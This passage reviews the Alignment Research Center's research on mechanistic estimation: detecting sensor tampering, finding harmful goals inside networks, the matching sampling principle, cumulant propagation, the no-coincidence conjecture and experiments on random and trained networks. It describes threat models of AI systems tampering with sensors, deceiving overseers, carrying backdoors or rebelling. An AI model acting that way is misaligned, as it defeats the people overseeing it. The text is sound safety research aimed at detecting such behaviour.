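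If mechanisms could be indistinguishable in this way, other methods would also be undermined. Rewarding a model for honest answers would not help if gradient descent could not train it to tell tampering from success. Interpretability would not help either, because there would be no efficient test to find. A single mathematical example would matter to ARC, which wants methods that work in the worst case, even though it would not show that cameras and happy people behave this way.

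ARC considers several ways around the problem. Developers could add redundant sensors and study how they might fail, until tampering became harder than doing the real task. But a successful rebellion could erase the sensors' records, and safety would depend on the defenders keeping a physical advantage over AIs that would otherwise tamper. Developers could instead build sensors that an AI could corrupt only deliberately, then look for signs of tampering in the system that proposes actions. This might work even if the system that predicts the actions' results could not distinguish tampering from real success, but the proposing system might not distinguish them either.

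ARC also suggests designing a detector for cases where an AI "knows" that it is tampering. This would require a definition of knowledge, which ARC admits is a vague concept. Developers would have to check separately that the AI understood its situation well enough for the detector to be useful.

### Looking for a harmful goal or plan

Researchers could also look for a harmful goal inside the model before it affects anything outside. *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* argues that this could be easier than judging the consequences of the model's actions. Whether an action deceives somebody depends on that person and the surrounding world as well as the AI. People cannot reliably predict such effects in a complicated environment, especially when the AI is smarter than they are. But when a model searches for plans internally, the goal of that search is part of the model. A general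 process for comparing plans needs a goal to compare them against, and the model has to represent that goal in its own terms.

Developers would still need a definition precise enough to identify goals in a trained network, and the essay concedes that current definitions of internal optimisation may be very confused. Looking inside the model avoids having to predict the outside world, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient test. The 3SAT construction showed that it can be hard to determine whether a ReLU network can produce a bad output, even though the answer depends only on the weights.

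A model could also cause deception without any part of it looking deceptive. For example, it might use an existing service that achieves the model's goal through deception, without working out how the service does so. Winer of the Alignment Research Center makes the related point that each neuron may be harmless by itself, so checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from how they interact.

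A commenter on *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* objects that developers should care mainly about whether an AI tries to deceive people, less about whether it succeeds. Researchers could study such attempts in simple environments, even if they could not tell whether a given real-world output was part of a deceptive plan. The essay's author agrees that this would provide some evidence, but expects the risk to depend on the environment. For example, explaining why a protein recipe is safe gives an AI many more ways to affect the world than writing code with a backdoor.

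In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a way to avoid defining intention. The method would estimate a chess program's chance of winning without reporting whether the program was trying. The estimate would be lower in games where the program had stopped trying, because the explanation behind the estimate would include how trying helps the program win. This works for chess because the rules define winning.

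### Is alignment in the weights at all?

Human intentions have no equivalent rules. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they intend, the context and what happens in the world. The weights determine what the model computes, but not which differences in that computation matter to people. The commenter compares this to judging whether an employee acted as a manager intended. That may depend on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how others were affected, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. The commenter accepts that mechanistic methods could check narrower properties, such as whether a model accessed forbidden data or took an irreversible action without confirmation.

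Christiano did not reply to this comment directly, but he answered a similar question about how an explanation would preserve the intended meaning of alignment. ARC is working on computational questions with precise definitions, and plans to move to observable events that are still easy to define. He hopes to refer to things that are harder to define as the causes of patterns people observe. For example, the presence of a diamond would be whatever causes a certain pattern of sensor readings. He called this far from a complete story.

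Winer also accepts that somebody must supply a standard from outside the model. He wants a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world by how good they are, even if it is too slow to use in practice. It would have to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that the world had improved, and he considers this the most neglected part of ARC's research. Developers who only want to prevent catastrophes could use a much narrower standard, but they would still have to decide which outcomes are catastrophic and how far into the future to look for them.

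## How can understanding a network's mechanism be turned into smaller problems?

In its current research, ARC mostly sets aside the question of what counts as dangerous. Given a distribution of inputs and a function that turns a network's output into a number, ARC tries to estimate the average of that number. If the function is a catastrophe detector, the average is the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers can check, by proof or experiment, whether an estimation method matches sampling on one class of networks before they move on to the next.

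The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how understanding a network could help. Suppose researchers discover that a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and work out from the structure of the network and its inputs that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, whereas ARC reckons that estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

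Three million runs, one million per condition, would give only a crude estimate. Each condition would hold once on average in its million runs, but there is a 37% chance that it never would. The chance that at least one of the three never holds is about 75%, in which case the estimated product is zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the product would typically be within about 17% of the right answer, and this would still take a tiny fraction of the runs that direct sampling needs.

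A mistake about independence would cause a far larger error. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Even if a common cause produces all three on only one input in a billion, the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion. Testing the conditions separately would never reveal this dependence.

### A hundred inputs that all return 1

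ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, but it has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, a mechanistic method deduces an estimate from the network's structure, while sampling uses some of the network's outputs to infer what the others are probably like.

Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs. A simple argument from its structure suggests that the average output is 0, and nothing else is known about it. Somebody then runs it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the original guess of 0 for the rest. If the network always returns 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, but a mechanistic estimator may return 1 only if it has that explanation.

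The rule against generalising from samples makes sense for deceptive alignment, where a network's tested behaviour may be a poor guide to the rest, although in most situations it would be foolish to ignore a hundred results out of a hundred. Winer of the Alignment Research Center also applies the rule to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general, but it is allowed to choose at random which inputs to examine.

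Winer makes an exception for the input distribution, since nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Gradient descent has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to fool us, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way unless somebody has poisoned the data. He therefore thinks it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic.

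A mechanistic estimate can still be badly wrong. Winer's example is the proportion of whole numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. One could assume that about half do, and that knowing the answer for one number doesn't help predict the others. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. ARC claims that if such an assumption fails, some argument explains the failure, and that an estimator could use this argument as advice.

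### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's attempt to state this precisely. Let M be an architecture and θ a set of weights, so that M_θ is a particular network, including whatever function scores its output. The explanation is π, and G is the estimator. In its first form, the principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

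- G takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of M_θ.
- The squared error of its estimate is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x) over random inputs x.
- G is mechanistic.

The first two limits describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs. If ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

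This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context c, which is drawn at random only after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must then estimate the average output over x for that c. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so even an explanation as long as a trillion-weight network could not list all the answers. ARC doesn't require accuracy for every context, because c might encode a complicated program, and an explanation written beforehand could contain nothing about it.

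Hilton has suggested that the principle might offer a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value. Unlike most interpretability research, it doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". Let T be any training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights. The seed determines the initial weights and the choice of training examples. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. If explaining took as long as training, developers would pay twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

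The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose T tries thousands of random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. E can record from T's search that the weights were selected for being unusual, but it may have no short proof of this. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee covers T and E together. The guarantee would not cover an explanation that came with a network from an unknown source.

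### Which parts are worst-case?

| Version | Must hold for every | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | Architecture, set of weights and tolerance | Inputs and contexts |
| Train and explain | Architecture, training algorithm and tolerance | Inputs, contexts and training seeds |
| Random networks | Architecture and tolerance | Inputs and weights |

The main version covers networks that an adversary has built. This doesn't contradict the results on obfuscated backdoors, because in those results the defender lacks the secret key, while here the explanation may contain it. The "train and explain" version also covers malicious training algorithms, but it allows a different E for each T, so it could be true even if nobody knew how to write the right E for gradient descent. It also permits large errors on a few unlucky seeds.

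All three versions average over inputs, so they address how often a network fails rather than whether it can fail at all. To get closer to the worst case, ARC would combine them with adversarial training, searching for the input distribution that makes catastrophes most likely.

For random networks, researchers don't need an explanation of the weights, because random weights have no history to describe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the weights as the context and tries to beat sampling on average over them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* puts several mathematical problems in this form, including one about random 3SAT formulas. In another, researchers draw several random directions and estimate the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. This is equivalent to estimating how often one layer of ReLU units outputs only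 zeros. Winer thinks researchers can easily divide this work. For example, one academic could extend a method to transformers while another studies a model from physics.

### Passing cumulants through a network

ARC's main method for random networks is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. This gives an estimate of the mean output without running any inputs through the network.

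A network with two hidden units is enough to show the idea. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. Applying ReLU to either one gives a mean of 1/√π, about 0.564, and a variance of 1 − 1/π, about 0.682. If the calculation passes on only these means, the final unit receives 0.564 + 0.564 − 1 = 0.128, and ReLU leaves this unchanged.

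That estimate is far too low, because h₁ + h₂ − 1 varies widely and ReLU removes only the negative values. Since h₁ and h₂ are independent, their variances add up to 1.363. If the calculation treats h₁ + h₂ − 1 as normal with mean μ = 0.128 and standard deviation σ = 1.168, the average after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) ≈ 0.533,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

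| What the calculation passes on | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Means only, from the inputs onwards | 0 |
| The correct means of h₁ and h₂ | 0.128 |
| Their means and variances | 0.533 |
| Their means, variances and third cumulants | 0.523 |
| Exact value | 0.526 |

The estimate of 0.533 is off by about 0.006. Sampling would need roughly 19,000 random inputs to have a typical error that small. The error arises because h₁ + h₂ is not normal. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time and has a long tail of large values. The third cumulant measures this lopsidedness, and correcting for it roughly halves the error. However, Wu and colleagues found that higher-order corrections can make the estimate worse in narrow networks.

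In a larger network, hidden units share inputs, so the algorithm also has to track covariances. Multiplying by a weight matrix is easy, since the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its parts. The algorithm replaces each ReLU with the polynomial that fits it best on average when the input is normally distributed. A tighter error tolerance requires higher-order cumulants, and the number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, a covariance matrix with 65,536 entries, and a table of third-order cumulants with nearly 17 million.

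The algorithm can safely leave out most high-order terms only if they are small. In a wide random network with n units per layer, the covariance of two different units is typically around 1/√n, or about 1/16 for 256 units. Later terms in the calculation contain higher powers of this number, which shrink quickly. But a unit's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm has to separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once.

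Training could make the neglected terms large. Suppose that a and b are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and c = ab. All three have mean 0 and every pair has covariance 0, but any two determine the third. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances might treat them as independent and put the probability that all three are +1 at 1/8, when it is 1/4. ARC suggests that an explanation could help by specifying particular third-order correlations for the estimator to track. For partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues propose separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part, but they leave the details to future work.

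### Why should an explanation exist?

ARC bases its view that explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in the decimal expansion of pi, but mathematicians would be astonished if 3 made up 11% of the digits for no reason.

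The reason can be an informal explanation rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians can explain this pattern informally, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, ARC thinks that because a trained network performs far better on its training data than a random network would, something about its structure must account for the difference.

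In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a version of the principle that could be proved or refuted. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros one time in 1,024. So about 1,024 of these inputs should produce such an output, and the chance that none do is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

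Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that a single efficient algorithm can recognise all these reasons. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and some advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does.

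The 99% is essential because if the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof, which most computer scientists doubt. The choice of coincidence also matters. Neyman first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could deal with those without any explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs.

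A follow-up essay, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture more useful if true, but is not evidence for it. Neyman admits that a proof might not settle what ARC wants to know, because the verifier might use advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

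### Can explanations be found at the cost of training?

The conjecture would not show that anybody can find the advice. ARC is also betting that it can be found, which is riskier. ARC originally hoped that explanations would be no larger than the networks they explain. Suppose that training worked by trying random changes to the weights and keeping the ones that helped. If each helpful change required a change to the explanation that was no larger, a similar random search could update the explanation in about the same time. ARC thought the argument might extend to gradient descent but did not prove it.

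ARC also found that explanations can be much larger than the rules they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a correlation between cells might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. Even so, finding the explanation may not take much computation. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause noticeable correlations only if they often arise by chance, so someone who simulated random cells for as long as the original computation ran would come across them too. This argument works for patterns that keep recurring, but a trigger that appears once in a billion inputs would be much harder to find this way.

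A more recent idea is that an explanation might be a compressed description of the network's weights. Suppose a network's second layer is an exact copy of its first. A method for random networks would treat the two layers as independent and could get the wrong answer. A description consisting of the first layer and an instruction to copy it is shorter and makes the dependence explicit. ARC hopes to find an estimator that works on any description that cannot be efficiently shortened, and then run it on the compressed form of a trained network. *Competing with sampling* leaves it unclear whether a process running alongside training would have time to find the compression.

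The shortest description of a network is not always useful. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set, so a short program and a random seed would reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the entire training. Winer suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He describes much of this work as half-baked and says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of a structured network. He would regard continued failure to find one that it does understand as a serious warning sign.

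### From matching sampling to beating it

ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to beat sampling easily on trained ones. To see why, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple argument suggests 50%. Sampling needs around 10,000 runs to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator has to identify what in the circuit causes the one-percentage-point difference.

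Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same bit. For example, given the formula (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), an estimator that treats the two halves as independent puts the chance of a 1 at 1/16. The correct figure is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both halves. With an explanation that identifies the repetition, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that the output happens to be 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason to find, so the estimator has to check the combinations. If it has time for 512 runs, it can check half of them and count the others as 50/50. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for sampling 512 random inputs. With 1,024 runs, the mechanistic estimate would be exact. The advantage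 with 512 runs is modest because the circuit's remaining behaviour is arbitrary, which is why ARC claims only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general.

Wu and colleagues say the intuition behind the conjecture is that choosing deliberately what to check should never do worse than checking blindly. They call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. On this view, an estimator that matches sampling even on networks with almost no structure must already use whatever structure there is. A trained network should have a lot of structure, so much less would remain to check.

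The principle itself doesn't guarantee this, and matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model fails on one input in a trillion, and the estimator has time for a million runs. The standard deviation of the output is about 10⁻⁶, and the permitted error is a thousandth of that, or 10⁻⁹. That is a thousand times the failure rate, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. The safety benefit therefore depends entirely on beating sampling by a large factor, which ARC describes as a hope.

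Even a good estimate of a model's failure rate may not tell developers what they most want to know, such as whether the model ever fails catastrophically. An explanation might reduce the model's behaviour to a table of a trillion arbitrary entries, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being catastrophic. Before anyone checks the entries, the right estimate of the failure rate is one in a trillion. But there is a 37% chance that the table contains no catastrophic entry, and finding out could mean checking every one. An estimator could also be accurate on average over contexts, and for almost every date, but badly wrong about 2032.

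The most serious risk is that an explanation omits something important. For example, a mechanistic estimate can be wrong by a factor of a trillion if it treats three linked conditions as independent. The error of a sampling estimate doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network. Developers could compare the two methods on events common enough to sample, but agreement on those events would not show that the explanation is complete enough for rare ones.

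## How far have these methods got, and will they carry over to large models?

ARC's proofs and most of its measured gains over sampling apply to networks with random weights. Training starts from random weights, so this is a natural place to begin, but random networks have none of the learned structure that an explanation would need to describe. There are far fewer results for trained networks. The main ones are an unfinished method for one kind of two-layer network, a nearly complete account of a model with 32 parameters, and some older experiments on small language models in which a form of sampling did better.

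### Random half-spaces and other random products

In the simplest of these problems, researchers draw k random vectors in n dimensions and ask how likely a random point is to lie on the positive side of all of them. If the sides were independent, the probability would be 1/2^k. But vectors that point in similar directions have positive sides that overlap more, so the algorithm has to account for the angles between them.

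ARC's algorithm takes one vector at a time. After each step it replaces the result so far with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best, and at the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. Suppose there are two vectors of length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees. Treating the sides as independent gives 1/4. For normally distributed points, the best linear approximation to "x is on the positive side of v" is 1/2 + (v·x)/√(2π). Multiplying two of these together and averaging gives

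1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π) = 0.25 + 0.5/6.283 ≈ 0.330.

The exact answer is 1/3. In many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so v₁·v₂ is small and the neglected terms are even smaller. A tighter tolerance ε requires polynomials of higher degree. In n dimensions, ARC uses the largest degree d for which n^d is at most 1/ε², so with 100 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01 it would use quadratic polynomials.

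ARC reported in November 2025 that this algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. Similar methods estimate the permanent of a random matrix (like a determinant with every sign positive) and the number of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. ARC said in later notes that its methods roughly match or beat sampling on these problems, apart from factors that grow very slowly, except on the permanent, where they are further behind. The methods depend on symmetry. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces when the vectors come from an arbitrary normal distribution, and none for vectors that a learning algorithm has chosen.

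### Wide random networks

Cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics from layer to layer, has produced ARC's most developed result. Wu and colleagues consider networks with L hidden layers, n units in every layer, normal inputs, and independent normal weights with variance 2/n. One run takes about n² operations. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of about ε², so the total number of operations is proportional to n²/ε².

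Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed L, their basic algorithm achieves the same accuracy with the same amount of computation, up to a constant factor. A second version stores the cumulants more compactly and needs computation proportional to n/ε², if ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². At a width of 256, that would be 256 times less computation, ignoring constants that depend on the depth. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, although the researchers believe they could extend it to others. The error is an average over random weights.

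Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. To get the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the compact version's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for those with four. With eight layers, it was less accurate than sampling once the algorithm included fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. These comparisons count operations rather than time. Most of the algorithm's running time goes to steps that account for few of the operations, a problem the researchers expect better code to solve.

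Depth is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L layers of width n, the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where K is the highest order of cumulant the algorithm tracks. With K = 3 and the width fixed, going from 4 layers to 8 makes this bound 8 times larger, and going from 4 to 32 makes it 512 times larger. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or on a narrow network as the allowed error shrinks.

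The experiment most relevant to safety was about rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. Their algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. Sampling would need about six million runs to do as well. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about one in 50 million. But random networks have no hidden triggers, so these events were just the tail of a smooth distribution.

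### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and AIcrowd set up the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge for others to improve on these algorithms. The first phase used random networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, for which the conjectured limit on cumulant propagation's error is much weaker. An entry's score combined its error with the amount of computation it used, and lower was better. The most detailed account of this phase is *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), wrote with the help of a language model. When he updated it on 18 August 2026, the organisers had closed the phase but not yet announced results on held-out networks. They had also removed two entries whose scores were far better than any published technique could explain.

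Most of the strong methods he describes are refined forms of sampling. One of the best, by Team Puffi, runs the network on a fixed set of 66,048 directions that cover the space of inputs very evenly, and it scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Another participant, kaileh57, proved that for an idealised, infinitely wide network of this depth, no fixed set of that size can do more than about 0.02% better, as long as no point has negative weight. Substantial further gains therefore have to come from more efficient computation or from methods outside that class, such as those that use the particular network's weights.

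Team Puffi's entry already did some of this. It estimated the ninth layer's statistics mechanistically and used the difference from the sampled values to correct the final answer. The correction cut the error by 17.6% (confidence interval about 8% to 26%) and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The group's purely mechanistic entry was less successful. Its error was 77% lower than that of third-order cumulant propagation and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order version, with roughly 1/200 of the fourth-order version's compute. But its error was about eight times that of the fixed directions, and it scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. According to another participant's figures, sampling alone levelled off at around 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

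On this evidence, published mechanistic methods did not even match ordinary sampling on 32-layer networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the depth and lets the width grow. It also doesn't show that the approach can't improve. A participant called trim_qewas tested an estimator that was given the true mean and covariance of every layer, and it scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the exact third and fourth cumulants of individual units improved this to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The right statistics would be very useful, but nobody has published a way to deduce them from the weights at this depth without too much computation.

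### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer's. ARC wants a method that works on average over the random first-layer weights for every possible set of second-layer weights, so the goal is worst-case with respect to the trained weights.

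Cumulant propagation fails here because an arbitrary second layer can make high-order cumulants as important as low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network's output, before the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation consists of the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes it could learn alongside gradient descent. To turn them into an estimate, the algorithm must sum an infinite series of products of coefficients. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormously wide compared with the input. When ARC described the work in November 2025, it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths.

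Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors affect a similar class of networks, but their adversary tampers with the random numbers, while ARC's problem assumes the first layer is truly random. A complete solution to ARC's problem would therefore leave those backdoors in place, but it would show that an explanation can keep up with at least one simple form of training.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train networks. They trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide, using gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may become less reliable as training makes the weights less random.

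### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. ARC trained them on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one has 432 parameters and reads ten numbers, and ARC failed to understand it fully despite substantial effort.

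Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes a practical test of understanding a model: estimate its loss without sampling, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. He says this can be surprisingly difficult. For a 432-parameter model that is right about 95% of the time, testing 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to come at least as close, with no more computation, by analysing what the parameters do.

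In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He doubts that other approaches to interpretability can handle them either. A commenter replied that he had already calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights, but his code is private and the evidence he posted is a summary by a language model. In that summary, the calculated accuracy agrees with a sampling estimate to six decimal places. A sampling estimate that precise would normally need more than 100 billion inputs, so the two figures may come from the same inputs. If they do, their agreement doesn't show that he deduced the accuracy from the weights.

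### Earlier experiments on small language models

Before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, Gabriel Wu and Hilton studied rare outputs in transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often inputs from a specified distribution would make a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction for what comes next. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events.

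One of ARC's methods split the model's final activations into two parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine every sampled value of one part with every sampled value of the other, so 65,000 runs produced about four billion combinations. The rival method, importance sampling, changes the input distribution to make the rare token more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution produces an input 1,000 times as often as the old one, that input counts for a thousandth as much.

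Both methods beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, beat ARC's method. Because the test used real trained networks, this is a reason to worry that ARC's approach may not carry over to large models. But importance sampling only works if it finds such inputs, and it would never find the factors of RSA-2048. ARC's method also generalised from sampled activations, so it was not mechanistic in the sense ARC now uses.

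| Case | Weights | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces and random formulas | Random | Roughly matches or beats it |
| Width 256, two to four hidden layers | Random | Squared error 10 to 1,000 times smaller |
| Width 256, 32 layers | Random | Worse, among published mechanistic entries |
| One wide hidden layer | Second layer trained | Method unfinished |
| AlgZoo model with 432 parameters | Trained | ARC has not matched it |
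| Transformers with one to four layers | Trained | Better than ordinary sampling, worse than importance sampling |

### Could explaining a network cost far more than training it?

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can find the explanations efficiently. Mathematicians have long used informal arguments to predict things they can't prove, but nobody has created a formal language for such arguments, and he thinks doing so would be revolutionary. ARC would also need a way to score explanations, so that a search could improve them.

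A participant in the discussion answered that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from others, yet training with a simple score is enough for it to learn this. Matolcsi was not convinced, because training teaches a model whatever improves its performance. An explanation, however, has to reveal scheming even when doing so neither improves performance nor simplifies the description. It must also avoid wasting effort on other details that don't affect performance.

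In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that good explanations exist. He puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains at less than 50-50. His main evidence in favour is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand.

This is fairly weak evidence about neural networks, because people tend to notice patterns they can understand, and gradient descent doesn't select for such patterns. The AlgZoo models are evidence in the other direction, since training a network with 432 parameters takes little compute, but people have failed to explain it despite considerable effort. ARC hopes that gradient descent will also search for the explanations, so a comparison with human effort may not be fair. But ARC has not yet demonstrated such a search on a trained network that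 it considers fully explained. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training.

### What if the reason lies outside the network?

The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The weights contain this association, but no analysis of them could recover the reason for it, which is a series of events in American politics. Matolcsi concludes that explanations must take some facts as given, but he sees no clear limit on which ones. If we may assume that "Obama" follows "Barack" because it did in the training data, perhaps we may also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, because it did in testing. That would assume away the possibility of deception. The same difficulty arises when a model uses a search engine, because its success then depends on what is on the internet.

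Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its view. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, where the program and its inputs are completely specified. For example, an estimator should deduce how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than one could by playing games. He calls this a clean subproblem. If ARC fails at it, the reason can't be that the answer depends on unexplained facts about the world.

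For real-world inputs, the method would learn facts about the data and then analyse the model mechanistically, taking those facts as given. It would favour simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a model. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not select it.

Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an easy case in which inputs come from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. Researchers can use samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the network's average output for that distribution. If the "network" just squares its input and the mean and variance are both 1, averaging the squared samples directly takes about 50% more samples than this method to reach the same accuracy. The gain depends on knowing that the distribution is normal, and nobody has a comparable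 description of what people type into a chatbot. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on such problems. Christiano's reply makes the research easier to test, but it postpones the problem of unknown input distributions, which matters most for chatbots.

### Can anyone estimate a chatbot's rare outputs?

ARC's successful estimates concern numbers with simple definitions, such as the average of one output. For a chatbot, we might want to estimate how often it would give a user working instructions for a serious attack. That frequency depends on hundreds of successive tokens and on a catastrophe detector that may be another large model. Small errors can build up over such a calculation. If an estimator overstates the probability of each of 300 tokens by 2%, it overstates the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 380.

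A related worry is that an estimator's error can be far larger than the failure rate it is meant to measure, so small probabilities may be indistinguishable from noise. Hilton named this as one of Matolcsi's objections that concerned him most.

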